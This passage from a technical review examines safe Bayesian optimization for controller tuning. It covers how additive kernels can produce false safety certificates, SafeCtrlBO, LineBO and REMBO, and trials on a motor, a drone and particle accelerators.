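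An engineer can enlarge the square in stages and compute the contrast at each stage. In the first example, the contrast reaches two standard deviations at a step of about 0.45, even with one test per corner, while the unsafe region starts at 0.82. This works because the effect of a product term grows gradually. In the motor example, the contrast is zero for steps up to 0.41 because the first peak is still the higher one, so repeating the tests there would not reveal the interaction. The interaction becomes visible at a step of about 0.5, and the current exceeds its limit beyond 0.83. If the second peak rose more steeply, the interaction would become visible closer to the step where the current exceeds its limit.

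Changing several of many parameters at once can be more informative than checking pairs. In the ten-parameter example, detecting a single pair's contrast of 0.02 takes 100 repeats at each of four corners, even with full steps of 1. Changing five parameters together lowers g by 0.2 more than the model predicts, and the setting is still safe. The engineer could detect this difference at two standard deviations with 26 tests: eight at the seed, three at each of the five single changes, and three at the combined change. The saving depends on all the interactions having the same sign. Interactions of opposite signs can cancel in the combination the engineer checks and add up in another.

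SafeOpt doesn't include any such check. A result far outside its interval raises no alarm unless the engineer adds one.

### Choosing which parameters may interact

Engineers can base the groups on what they know about the machine. This uses no test results, so the guarantee holds if the knowledge is right. Binois and Wycoff (2022), in *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization*, recommend using expert knowledge whenever possible for the related task of deciding which parameters to include. Gardner, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering and Exploiting Additive Structure for Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of neural network training, where the learning rate and momentum are well known to interact, but momentum and the regularization weight do not interact strongly. Knowing which interactions are strong is enough for finding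 a good setting, but a certificate also has to account for weak interactions if there are many of them. A good decomposition is also difficult to reason about, especially if the function is not additive, as the review *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes.

When it is unclear whether two parameters interact, it is safer to include their interaction in the kernel, because an unnecessary interaction requires extra tests but a missing one can make certificates false. In the ten-parameter example, a second-order kernel would prevent the false certificate, but determining the whole box would take 56 tests instead of 11.

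When nobody knows the groups, most methods choose them by marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed results under a given kernel:

ln p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + λI) − (t/2) ln 2π,

with y, K and λ as in the posterior formulas and t the number of results. The first term is higher the better the kernel fits the results, and the second penalizes kernels that could have fitted almost anything.

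Ten parameters can be divided into disjoint groups in 115,975 ways, too many to score one by one, so Gardner and colleagues sample groupings instead. Their algorithm starts with all parameters in a single group. At each step, it proposes to split a random group or merge two, then accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability that depends mainly on how the likelihood would change. It averages over 50 sampled groupings to choose the next test. *Batched High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Structural Kernel Learning* (2017) also samples groupings but keeps only the one with the highest likelihood.

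Gardner and colleagues drew random additive functions of ten parameters and gave the algorithm 50 points for each. It found the true grouping in eight of ten runs. The method of Kandasamy and colleagues, which scores a handful of random groupings, never found one with a likelihood close to that of the true grouping. But the points were spread evenly over the whole cube, and a safe search can't collect such data until it has certified settings throughout the cube.

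Close to the seed, the likelihood barely distinguishes the true model from the best additive one, whichever sampling scheme is used. With steps of 0.1 and noise of 0.05, one round of tests at the four corners favours the true model by a factor of only about 1.005 on average.

In *High-dimensional Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Learned Variable Interactions*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid additional tests by training a classifier on the existing results to predict which of two settings has the higher value. They use these predictions to compare four corners, as in the contrast above. They count two parameters as interacting if changing one raises the objective at one value of the other and lowers it at another. The two gains in the first example would not count as interacting, even with perfect predictions, because raising either gain always lowers g. This makes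 sense for optimization, since the best value of each gain doesn't depend on the other, but safety also depends on how far g falls.

### The case for random groups

Ziomek and Bou-Ammar (2023), in *Are Random Decompositions all we need in High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation?*, argue against learning the groups. They constructed a function with a peak near (300, 300), formed by summing two one-parameter bumps, and a higher peak near (800, 800) that depends on both parameters jointly. All the initial data came from the region with both parameters below 600, where the function looks additive. A method that learns tree-shaped groupings by likelihood modeled the parameters as non-interacting and stayed at the lower peak.

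Their own method chooses groups without using the data. In each round, it draws a few random pairs of parameters that form no closed loop, and it models all other parameters as acting alone. With the same initial data, it found the higher peak. It also outperformed the learned trees on most problems with many parameters, such as a test function with 250. With few parameters, the learned trees were sometimes slightly better.

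To explain why randomness helps, Ziomek and Bou-Ammar define each round's misspecification error ε as the largest gap between the true function and the closest function the current kernel allows. They assume an adversary knows the selection rule and picks the worst function for it. Among rules that choose such tree-shaped groupings without looking at the data, drawing them uniformly at random gives the smallest expected total misspecification error. A fixed grouping does badly because the adversary can put the whole interaction on a pair of parameters that the grouping never includes.

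That result is about totals over many rounds, but a safety guarantee must hold in every round. With ten parameters, Ziomek and Bou-Ammar's settings would include two of the 45 pairs at a time, so any given pair would be missing from about 96% of rounds. In a safe search, each of those rounds could produce a false certificate like the one in the first example. More generally, Binois and Wycoff write that random structures avoid the risk of estimating the wrong structure from few data, but can add bias and variance of their own.

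Bardou, Thiran and Begin (2023), in *Relaxing the Additivity Constraints in Decentralized No-Regret High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, remove a different restriction, the limit that many additive methods place on group size to keep the computation manageable. On a function of 24 parameters with true groups of four, an earlier method limited to groups of one ended 11,760 short of the optimum, and another limited to groups of at most three ended 7,937 short. The new algorithm came within 496 without being given the groups and within 469 when given them. It still assumes that the function is a sum, although without a size limit that sum could be a single group containing every parameter. When the groups are unknown, it samples them from the data by the method of Gardner and colleagues, so the model can still miss an interaction that has no visible effect near the seed.

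### Choosing the kernel from the same data

The multiplier β in the safety theorem is valid for a kernel chosen before the tests. If the engineer uses the test results both to pick the kernel and to compute the intervals, the theorem no longer applies.

The milder one comes from choosing the kernel after seeing the data. Suppose the engineer has M candidate kernels, and g belongs to the RKHS of each with a norm of at most B. Each candidate's intervals then fail with probability at most δ, but choosing among the candidates afterwards may favour one whose intervals happen to have failed. Replacing δ with δ/M in the formula for β corrects for this, because all M sets of intervals then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For all 115,975 groupings of ten parameters, with δ = 0.01 and λ = R², the correction raises the smallest possible noise term in β from 3.0 to 5.7, which widens the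 intervals but doesn't make them useless.

More seriously, some candidates leave out an interaction that g has, so g lies outside their RKHS and no choice of δ or B makes their intervals valid. The likelihood may well select one of these candidates, because data from near the seed can look additive.

An engineer could test only settings that every candidate kernel certifies, instead of selecting one kernel. This is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if at least one candidate's function space contains g and its norm bound is valid. A kernel that treats all parameters as one joint interaction would usually meet this condition. But with that kernel included, the search could certify no more settings than with the joint kernel alone, which removes the advantage of additivity.

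Fiedler and colleagues take safety out of the kernel's hands. In their approach, a measured value y at a certified setting x certifies another setting x′ if

y − E − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0,

where E is a cap on the measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant, as in the original SafeOpt. The Gaussian process only decides which certified setting to test next, so a wrong grouping can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended the method to several safety functions and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car, which stayed on the track and violated no other safety constraint.

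In the first example, the smallest valid L on the square is about 1.7. Without noise, the test at (1,0) then certifies settings up to 0.8/1.7 = 0.47 away, and (1,1) stays uncertified. The drawback is that each test again certifies only a small ball around itself.

The guarantee now depends on L, which Menn and colleagues suggest estimating from a sensitivity analysis or simulations. Changing one gain at a time from the seed would give a slope of 0.2 for each gain, and therefore L = 0.28. With that value, the test at (1,0) would certify (1,1) after all, because 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52.

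## What have trials of additive kernels on controllers shown?

A research group based mainly in Singapore has tried additive kernels on an electric motor and a simulated drone, and the kernels helped to find good gains in both cases. We can learn much less from these trials about what happens when the assumed structure is wrong, because the motor's kernel allowed every possible interaction between gains and the drone's kernel left out only interactions among five or more.

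### The two stages of SafeCtrlBO

Wang and colleagues first posted their algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, in 2024 and have revised it since. Like SafeOpt, it starts from a safe seed and certifies settings by their lower bounds, but its models of f and g have additive kernels. The user chooses how many tests to use for expanding the certified set.

During this expansion stage, the algorithm considers only settings on the edge of the certified set, where the lower bound for some g is within a small tolerance of zero. It tests the one with the largest standard deviation. In the second stage, it tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound for f. This greedy rule did worse than SafeOpt in the comparison by Sui and colleagues, but here the algorithm uses it only after the certified set has had time to grow.

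The edge rule takes much less computation than SafeOpt's search for expanders because it needs only bounds that the algorithm has already computed, but the test it chooses may not be the best one for expanding the set. Wang and colleagues justify the rule when the model's variance increases outward through the certified set, and call it a heuristic otherwise. This condition can fail with a first-order kernel. In the earlier example with two gains, after noise-free tests at the seed and at both single changes of 0.3, the standard deviation is 0 at the seed, 0.06 at (0.15, 0.15) and 0 again at (0.3, 0.3). When the condition fails, the rule can waste tests, but the tests are no less safe because both stages test only certified settings.

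The paper's theorem also gives a sufficient number of expansion tests, which is a product of D factors, one for each parameter. If every factor were 5, this number would be 15,625 for six parameters and almost 10 million for ten. Actual runs may need far fewer tests, but the theorem doesn't show that additivity keeps the number needed from growing exponentially with D.

Wang and colleagues argue that learning is faster with a first-order kernel because the information bound grows only linearly with D. In the journal version, they add that the faster rate requires f and g to be roughly additive in the same groups of parameters as the kernel. They expect this of a controller with nested loops because the inner loops usually react much faster than the outer one. The cost of a run should then be roughly a sum of inner-loop effects, outer-loop effects and a few low-order interactions. This argument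 concerns the cost, and a safety limit on the highest current in a run can behave differently, as the example with two current peaks showed. Wang and colleagues also warn that not every function has a small norm in a low-order additive space.

### Tests on known functions

Wang and colleagues first compared SafeCtrlBO with other methods on three artificial functions of 2, 6 and 10 parameters, with 100 runs on each. None of the safe methods violated the safety threshold. The algorithm by Bardou and colleagues, an additive method without safety constraints, violated it 1,009 times with two parameters, 3,820 times with six and 12,557 times with ten.

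These counts show that the functions had many unsafe settings, but not that additive kernels are safe, because the safe methods with ordinary kernels also had no violations.

The ten-parameter function could have been a hard test for a low-order kernel. It is a Gaussian bump, which is a product of ten one-parameter factors and not a sum. Suppose that the safety threshold for such a function is a score of 0.4 and that the seed scores 0.5. Moving the first parameter to its best value doubles the score to 1.0, and moving any one of seven others lowers it by 15%, to 0.425. All of these single changes are safe. For all eight changes together, a first-order model predicts

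0.5 + 0.5 − 7 × 0.075 = 0.475,

and without noise it would certify the combination. The true score is 1.0 × 0.85⁷ = 0.32, which is unsafe. SafeCtrlBO avoids this particular error because its kernel includes all interaction orders.

A count of violations also covers only the settings that a search tests. In the earlier ten-parameter example, 11 of the 1,024 certified corners were unsafe, and 100 tests at randomly chosen corners would miss all 11 about a third of the time. On an artificial function, researchers can check every certificate by computing the true value at each certified setting.

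### The motor trial

Wang and colleagues ran SafeCtrlBO five times on the motor with six gains, with 100 tests per run. Its best score was 28.8, compared with 11.7 for the starting gains and 23.7 for the next-best method. SafeCtrlBO differs from the other methods in both its kernel and its rule for choosing tests, so we can't tell from these scores how much the kernel contributed.

SafeCtrlBO violated the safety threshold in 39 of its 500 tests (about 8%). Two other methods that also search all six gains at once had 39 and 61 violations.

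Wang and colleagues explain such violations by dividing limits into soft and hard ones. A system can occasionally cross a soft limit without harm, but crossing a hard limit can damage it. They treat the threshold in the motor trial as a soft limit. As a final safeguard, they recommend conventional hardware interlocks, which work independently of the statistical model. The division makes sense for a motor on a test bench, but it means the trial doesn't demonstrate the strict safety that SafeOpt's theorem guarantees.

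Some violations are likely even if the model is correct. If β = 2, the predicted value at the edge of the certified set is two of the model's standard deviations above the threshold. If the measurement noise is as large as the model's uncertainty there, about 8% of measurements at the edge will fall below the threshold by chance. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether the 39 violations came from noise, a poor model or both.

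The safety theorem doesn't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues aim for at most a 5% chance of any unsafe test, but they set β to 2, which they call a heuristic choice. Stenger and colleagues say that such a choice can still make a search usefully cautious, but that safety also depends heavily on kernel settings such as the length-scale. They cite a trial on an autonomous racing car in which badly chosen settings led to safety violations.

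Three variants of LineBO, a method that searches along one line at a time, had 1, 4 and 5 violations on the motor. These counts are not comparable with the 39, because the number of violations depends on where a method tests as well as on how reliable its intervals are. In its first stage, SafeCtrlBO tests settings whose lower bound is right at the threshold. LineBO searches along lines through the best setting found so far, where there is usually more margin, and it explores far less of the six-dimensional space.

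### A kernel that allows every interaction

The motor trial used the sum of all six interaction orders, so the kernel has 63 parts: 6 for single gains, 15 for pairs, 20 for triples, 15 for groups of four, 6 for groups of five and 1 for all six gains together. In the journal version's formula, every part has the same weight, so the single-gain parts account for only about 10% of the prior variance.

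This kernel behaves very differently from a first-order one. The table below compares both with the ordinary joint kernel on two examples from earlier sections. In each example, the engineer has tested the seed and each of two changes alone, without noise, and wants to know whether making both changes together is safe. Raising both gains by 0.3 is safe (g = 0.5), and raising both by 1 is unsafe (g = −0.4). All three kernels take six gains as input and use a prior variance of 1, a length-scale of 0.5 and β = 2.

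| Kernel | Standard deviation, safe change | Lower bound, safe change | Standard deviation, unsafe change | Lower bound, unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| All six orders | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.68 | −0.78 |
| Joint kernel only | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.98 | −1.77 |

The kernel with all six orders certifies the safe change, which the joint kernel narrowly fails to do, and does not certify the unsafe one. It still benefits from additivity, because its low-order parts use information from the single changes to predict the effect of the combination. But its uncertainty grows with the size of the changes, which allows for a possible interaction between them.

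The motor trial therefore supports using a kernel that favours low-order interactions but can also represent high-order ones. It doesn't test the assumption that a controller's safety function has only low-order interactions. If the six gains interacted strongly, the search might need more tests to learn those interactions.

The same caution applies to an earlier trial that Wang and colleagues mention. Researchers used safe Bayesian optimization with additive kernels to tune a gantry, a machine that moves a tool along two axes. The gantry's three control loops were independent, so there was less potential for interactions than in the motor's nested loops.

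### Choosing the orders from data

Including every order takes more computation as the number of gains grows. In *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to keep only the most useful orders. They simulated a drone flying a figure of eight in a vertical plane. Three controllers, with three gains each, steered its horizontal position, height and tilt, so there were nine gains to tune.

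They first evaluated 36 settings spread across the whole range of the gains, then gave each order q a score based on how well its kernel fitted the results. With an approximation that speeds up the calculation, the score amounts to

C_q = (μ/n) · yᵀ(K_q + μI)⁻¹y,

where y lists the n = 36 results, K_q is the table of kernel values for order q, and μ is a constant that controls how strongly the score penalizes complexity. A lower score is better. Up to a constant factor, this is the first term of the marginal likelihood, without the second term's penalty for overly flexible kernels.

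Orders 2, 3 and 4 had the lowest scores, so Zheng and colleagues built their kernel from these. But order 4 scored only 1.7% worse than order 2, and order 5, which they left out, only 0.5% worse than order 4. They averaged the scores over 1,000 repetitions, which reduces the randomness in the approximation but can't make up for having only 36 results. Even if nine gains interact only in pairs, determining the function at every corner of a box takes 46 tests.

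The scores may also reflect the size of the kernels. As the formulas are written, the order-4 kernel is a sum of 126 products of base kernels, while the order-9 kernel is a single product. Multiplying a kernel by a constant greater than 1 lowers its score on the same data, so orders with many products have an advantage unrelated to the drone. The three orders with the fewest products (9, 1 and 8) had the three worst scores.

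The selected kernel nevertheless worked well for tuning. Zheng and colleagues report that the tracking reward rose from −62.7 to −35.9, a 43% improvement. On their overall performance measure, the search with this kernel reached about 81 after roughly 80 tests. A kernel that combined only the first and ninth orders stayed below 80 over 150 tests, and LineBO reached 68.6 in 200 tests. Ordinary Bayesian optimization with the selected kernel and no safety constraint ended slightly below 81, which suggests that the constraint barely reduced performance.

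A kernel of order 4 is still a fairly weak assumption for nine gains. It excludes interactions among five or more gains, but determining the rest would require testing 256 of the 512 corners of a box. In a second selection step, Zheng and colleagues ranked the gains by importance using a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees. The final kernel favours the most influential gains. This helps the search for a good setting, but a gain with little effect on tracking may still affect safety.

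The trial can't show whether the method would have overlooked such a gain, because safety was not a separate function. Zheng and colleagues included it in the performance measure by penalizing flights that ended early, usually because the drone had hit the boundary of the simulated space. They counted settings with a negative total as unsafe. The penalty depends on the square of the fraction of the flight completed, so a flight that ends after 90% of its planned steps gets 19% of the penalty for one that ends immediately. Whether a late collision counts as unsafe therefore depends on how the penalty is scaled and how well the drone tracked its path until then.

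Zheng and colleagues report that their method tested no unsafe settings after the first 20 tests, whereas the unconstrained search tested unsafe settings several times. This count leaves out the first 20 tests, when the model had the least data and its certificates depended most on the kernel. It also leaves out the 36 settings used to choose the orders, which the sampling method spread across the whole range without regard to safety. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real drone the engineer would have to fly those settings before the safe search began.

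## How can a search confined to a line or a random subspace stay safe?

Certifying untested settings with an additive kernel requires assuming that g has a simple form throughout the parameter space. An engineer who doubts that assumption can instead test only settings on a line or low-dimensional slice through the safe seed. This requires no new assumption about g. If the kernel and the norm bound B are valid for all D parameters together, they are also valid on the slice, so the safety theorem still applies. But the slice may miss the best settings.

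### Restricting the search or the model

A slice consists of all settings of the form x₀ + Ay, where x₀ is the safe seed, A is a D × d matrix, and y is a list of d numbers that the search chooses. Each column of A is a direction in parameter space. If A has one column, the slice is a line.

Suppose a controller has two gains, measured as changes from the seed, and its safety function is g = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 1.2x₂. Two engineers test only settings with x₂ = 0, and both find that g(1,0) = 0.5. One restricts the search, so she can certify only settings with x₂ = 0. The other restricts the model by assuming that g does not depend on x₂. The result at (1,0) then also applies to (1,1), which enters the certified safe set with a lower bound of 0.5, although the true value there is −0.7.

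Both engineers ran the same tests, so you can't tell from the list which restriction each relied on. Anyone who uses results from a restricted search to approve a setting off the slice is relying on a restricted model.

### Why the norm bound carries over

Let h(y) = g(x₀ + Ay) be the safety function on the slice, and let the kernel on the slice be

k_A(y, y′) = k(x₀ + Ay, x₀ + Ay′).

If g has an RKHS norm of at most B under k, then h has a norm of at most B under k_A.

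To see why, we can split g into two parts. The first is a weighted sum of kernel bumps centred on points in the slice, or a limit of such sums, and the second is orthogonal to all of those bumps. In an RKHS, the inner product of a function with the bump centred on x is the function's value at x, so the second part is zero everywhere on the slice. Dropping it leaves g's values on the slice unchanged and, because the parts are orthogonal, can't increase the norm. *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) describes the norm of h as the smallest norm of any function on the full space that agrees with h on the slice. Since g is one of these functions and its norm is at most B, the norm of h is also at most B.

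For example, let g be a squared-exponential bump of height 2 and length-scale 0.5, so its norm is 2. If the bump's centre is 0.5 away from a line, then g on that line is a one-dimensional bump of height 2·exp(−0.5), about 1.21, and its norm there is also about 1.21.

*Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) proves that the rule holds for any map from y to settings, including non-linear ones. For example, a controller might round each gain to a value its hardware can store, which moves the tested setting slightly off the slice. The guarantee still holds if the engineer computes the kernel from the rounded settings.

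The posterior mean, the variance and the multiplier β depend on the settings only through kernel values. Since k_A gives the same kernel values as k, the confidence intervals on the slice match those of the full D-dimensional model. g may vary in every direction, because the search stays on the slice and does not predict g outside it.

A single test covers a much larger share of a line than of the full space. In the earlier example with ten parameters, the seed certified a ball of radius 0.24, which is about a millionth of the cube. The same ball covers 47% of a line through the seed along which only one parameter changes, and 15% of a diagonal from corner to corner. If every test certified a ball of this size, three tests could cover the first line and seven could cover the diagonal, but the whole cube would take more than 700,000.

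### Searching one line after another

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) introduced LineBO, which Wang and colleagues later used for comparison on their motor. In each round, LineBO starts at the best setting found so far, chooses a direction and runs Bayesian optimization along the line through that setting in that direction.

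The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line. This removes most of SafeOpt's computation because the certified settings on a line form an interval, only its two ends can be expanders, and a grid of a few hundred points is enough regardless of the number of parameters.

All lines normally share one model of f and g over the full parameter space, so results from earlier lines narrow the intervals on later ones. The safety theorem covers all settings and rounds at once with probability 1 − δ. The search can therefore change lines as often as needed and use earlier results to choose the next direction without weakening the guarantee.

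Kirschner and colleagues also allow a separate model for each line, which is faster to compute. An engineer who plans to search K lines this way should replace δ with δ/K, so that the chance of an unsafe test on any of the K lines stays below δ. For 100 lines, δ = 0.01 and λ = R², this raises the smallest possible noise term in β from 3.0 to 4.3.

LineBO can choose its directions at random or change one parameter at a time. A third variant, DescentLineBO, first makes about 2D small test steps around the current best setting to estimate the direction in which f improves fastest, then searches along that direction. These steps leave the line, so running SafeOpt on the line doesn't make them safe, and the pseudocode in the 2019 paper doesn't check them against the certified safe set. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues,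 2022) presents a later version that restricts these steps to certified settings too.

### Effective dimension and the number of lines

How quickly random lines lead to a good setting depends on the effective dimension of f, the smallest number of directions along which f varies. Formally, it is the smallest d_e such that, for some d_e-dimensional linear subspace, f(x) equals f at the projection of x onto that subspace for every x. The function f(x) = −(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², for example, has three parameters but an effective dimension of 1, because only their sum matters. Free electron lasers have such redundant parameters, according to Kirschner and colleagues.

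For random directions and no safety constraint, they prove that after K lines the gap between the best setting found and the optimum is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

( ln(1/δ) / K )^(2/(d_e − 1)),

plus the error that remains from searching each line imperfectly. The number of parameters D does not appear in the exponent. LineBO also doesn't need to know d_e.

The exponent comes from the chance that a random line hits a small target. Near its peak, a smooth function falls with the square of the distance, so the settings whose values are within τ of the optimum include a ball with radius proportional to √τ. The share of directions from a given starting point that hit a small ball is proportional to the ball's radius raised to the power d_e − 1. Directions along which f is constant don't make the target harder to hit, because the target extends along them.

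If the ball's radius is a tenth of its distance from the starting point, about one random line in 200 hits it when d_e = 3. When d_e = 11, only about one in 40 billion does. To halve the gap τ, the search has to hit a ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of √2, which multiplies the number of lines by 2^((d_e − 1)/2):

| Effective dimension | The gap falls like | Lines needed to halve the gap |
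|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/K | 2 times as many |
| 5 | 1/K^(1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 11 | 1/K^(1/5) | 32 times as many |
| 21 | 1/K^(1/10) | 1,024 times as many |

These rates apply when the search has to find the best peak by chance. Once it is on the slope of a peak, it progresses much faster because almost every line leads some way uphill. On a round peak with 40 parameters, a perfect search along one random line closes on average 1/40 of the remaining gap in height, so about 28 lines halve it. In practice, LineBO therefore works best as a local search from a fairly good starting point. Kirschner and colleagues found in simulations that its performance depended strongly on where it started.

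### Settings that straight lines cannot reach

Neither result shows that SafeLineBO finds the best setting a safe search could reach. Kirschner and colleagues prove that each line search is safe, but point out that searching along lines can fail when the safe region is U-shaped.

Suppose two parameters run from 0 to 3, and settings are unsafe where x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is above 1. The safe region has two vertical arms joined by a strip at the bottom. The seed is at (0.5, 2.5) in the left arm, the best setting is at (2.5, 2.5) in the right arm, and f falls with distance from the best setting. LineBO moves right to (1, 2.5), the best setting in the left arm, and stalls there because any line to the right arm crosses the unsafe gap and every safe setting it can reach on a line has a lower f. To get around the gap, LineBO would have to move down through settings with lower f, but it always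 starts the next line from the best setting found so far. SafeOpt in the full plane can go around because it also tests expanders with a low f.

If the safe region is convex, the straight path from any safe setting to the best one is safe. Even then, the search can slow down when the best setting lies on the boundary, as Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) explain in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. At a boundary setting, only some directions both improve f and lead back into the safe region. On a flat boundary, if the direction of steepest improvement is 10 degrees from pointing straight out of the safe region, one random line in 18 contains a safe improvement, and at 1 degree, one in 180 does. This angle shrinks as the search approaches the optimum.

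Usmanova and colleagues compared SafeLineBO with their own gradient-based method on a bump-shaped objective with 2, 10 and 20 parameters. SafeLineBO struggled when the best setting was on the safety boundary, but could be very efficient when the boundary was far away.

According to *BOIDS* (2024), LineBO also finds worse settings than newer high-dimensional methods in ordinary optimization, possibly because its directions are random and each line offers few settings to choose from. Safe optimization has fewer alternatives, and Bottero and colleagues, whose method doesn't need a grid, still follow LineBO in choosing each test along a random line when there are many parameters.

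### Trials on two particle accelerators

Kirschner and colleagues tested LineBO on SwissFEL, a free electron laser in Switzerland that accelerates electrons and makes them emit short X-ray pulses. Operators regularly retune it to increase the pulse energy. Machine experts chose 5 to 40 parameters for the trials, including magnet currents and beam positions. Each test averaged ten consecutive pulses at 25 pulses per second.

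The team deliberately detuned the machine, then ran DescentLineBO and Nelder–Mead, a standard search method in the accelerator community, twice each from the same starting point. DescentLineBO improved the pulse energy faster and reached a higher final value. Another run of 600 tests took about 15 minutes, only about four of them spent on measurement, and reached a higher pulse energy than the operators' previous setting. The team also reported a single successful run with 40 parameters.

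Bad settings can make the machine lose electrons, which damages equipment, but the team couldn't use the loss monitors at the time for technical reasons. They used a minimum pulse energy as the safety limit instead, and the safe version stayed above it. This was an easier test of safety than electron loss would have been, because the safety function was the pulse energy minus a threshold, so raising the pulse energy also increased the safety margin. Electron losses could rise even as the pulse energy improves.

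The 2022 trials by Kirschner and colleagues had more realistic limits. At the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator, they tuned magnets to reduce beam losses while keeping 224 signals within their limits. Exceeding a limit can trigger an interlock, which shuts off the beam automatically. In a first experiment with five magnets and a weak beam, none of the safe LineBO variants triggered an interlock. Nelder–Mead triggered one at step 12 and an unconstrained LineBO variant at step 19.

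At full beam intensity, with 16 magnets, the variant that followed estimated improvement directions completed two runs without an interlock. The variant that changed one magnet at a time triggered an interlock after about 110 steps, even though it was designed to be safe. This experiment used a single safety function, the smallest margin across the 224 signals, with no extra allowance for noise.

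Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the combined function was not smooth enough for the model, or that noise pushed a signal over its limit. The smallest of several margins has a kink wherever the signal closest to its limit changes, as with the two current peaks in the earlier motor example. Under a smooth kernel like theirs, a function with such kinks has no finite norm. Searching along a line doesn't solve this, because the norm bound is guaranteed to hold on the line only if it holds for the full function.

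They also returned to SwissFEL, this time with 16 loss monitors, again combined into one constraint. They observed no losses during optimization. The search avoided harmful settings, but the trial doesn't show how well the model would have responded to rising losses.

Searching along a line also lets operators inspect the search on a simple plot, which they couldn't do with a certified region in 16 dimensions. The operators could watch the measurements, the model's predictions and the certified interval along the current line. If the model looked too smooth for the data, they could shorten the length-scale before the search went further.

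### A random subspace instead of a line

When f has a low effective dimension, searching a single random subspace can be enough. Wang, Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues (2013) call this method REMBO in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*. They draw a D × d matrix A with independent standard normal entries and search over y for the best value of f(Ay). They designed REMBO for optimization without safety constraints.

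Suppose f varies along only d_e directions, and let E be a matrix with these directions as its columns. Then f(x) depends only on the d_e numbers in Eᵀx. To match the value of f at the optimum x*, the search needs a y with

EᵀA y = Eᵀx*.

This is a system of d_e equations with d unknowns. Because A is random, the equations are independent with probability 1, so they have a solution whenever d is at least d_e. For instance, if a problem has two parameters and only x₂ matters, almost any line through the origin passes through every value of x₂.

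This argument does not depend on D. Wang, Hutter and colleagues added as many as a billion irrelevant parameters to a function of two parameters, and REMBO performed just as well. When they tuned 14 parameters of an image classifier that all seemed to matter, REMBO found reasonable settings with a three-dimensional subspace, but ordinary Bayesian optimization could do better.

Real parameters have limits. If each must lie between −1 and 1, the solution Ay may fall outside this box. REMBO then moves it to the nearest setting in the box by clipping any parameter that exceeds its limits. The search must also confine y to a bounded region, which may not contain the solution. In an experiment with d = 2 and 25 parameters, only two of which affected f, the region missed the optimum in 13 of 50 runs. If the 500 tests are split among four random matrices, the chance that all four miss the optimum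 is about 0.5%, compared with 26% for one matrix.

### Why the subspace must pass through the seed

Every REMBO subspace passes through x = 0, the centre of the box, because Ay is zero when y is zero. This is a convenient starting point for ordinary optimization, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe. In the drone trial, for example, the allowed range included gains that would have caused a crash.

A random subspace through the centre almost never contains a seed that lies elsewhere. The seed's certificate could still cover part of the subspace if the seed were close enough to it, but with many parameters it rarely is. Suppose ten parameters each run from 0 to 1 and the seed differs from the centre by 0.2 in each. A random plane through the centre typically passes about 0.57 from the seed, but the seed in the earlier example certifies settings only up to 0.24 away, so the search would have no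 certified setting to start from.

Replacing Ay with x₀ + Ay ensures that the search includes the seed x₀, since y = 0 gives that point. REMBO's argument for an unlimited parameter range still holds, because the equations become EᵀAy = Eᵀ(x* − x₀), which have a solution under the same condition.

If the parameters have limits, though, a seed near the edge leaves less room to search. For example, ten parameters might each range from 0 to 1, with a search line that changes all of them by equal amounts, some up and some down. The line extends a distance of 1.58 each way from the centre before it reaches the limits, but only 0.32 each way from a seed with every parameter at 0.1.

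A safe search also needs a larger subspace than REMBO's condition requires. The equations only ensure that some setting on the slice has the same f as the best safe setting. Its g may differ, so it may be unsafe. To match both values, d must be at least the number of directions along which f or g varies. If f varies along three directions and g along four others, d must be at least 7. Even then, the safe region on the slice may not connect the seed to the matching setting. A subspace that is too small makes the search miss good settings, but the search stays safe because the certificate doesn't depend on the effective dimension.

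### When the model on the slice is wrong

The certificate depends on using the right kernel on the slice. REMBO allows two choices. One computes the kernel from the clipped settings in all D dimensions, as the norm rule requires. The other applies a squared-exponential kernel directly to y, which is simpler but can give a very inaccurate measure of how similar two settings are.

For example, take D = 100, a length-scale of 0.5, a noise-free seed value of 1 and β = B = 2. The entries of A have a typical size of 1, so changing one coordinate of y by 0.05 moves the setting by about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. The correct kernel value is then exp(−0.5) = 0.61, which gives a lower bound of −0.98, too low to certify the new setting from the seed. A kernel on y with the same length-scale uses the distance in y, which is only 0.05. Its value is 0.995, which gives a lower bound of 0.80 and certifies the setting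 without justification.

A shorter length-scale for y would correct the average stretch, but A stretches some directions more than others. For a squared-exponential kernel with a single length-scale, the correct kernel on an unclipped slice is

k_A(y, y′) = exp( −(y − y′)ᵀAᵀA(y − y′) / (2ℓ²) ).

The engineer knows A and has already chosen ℓ, so there is nothing to estimate. Alternatively, the engineer can make the columns of A perpendicular and of length 1, which leaves the subspace unchanged. Then AᵀA is the identity matrix, and the ordinary kernel on y is correct.

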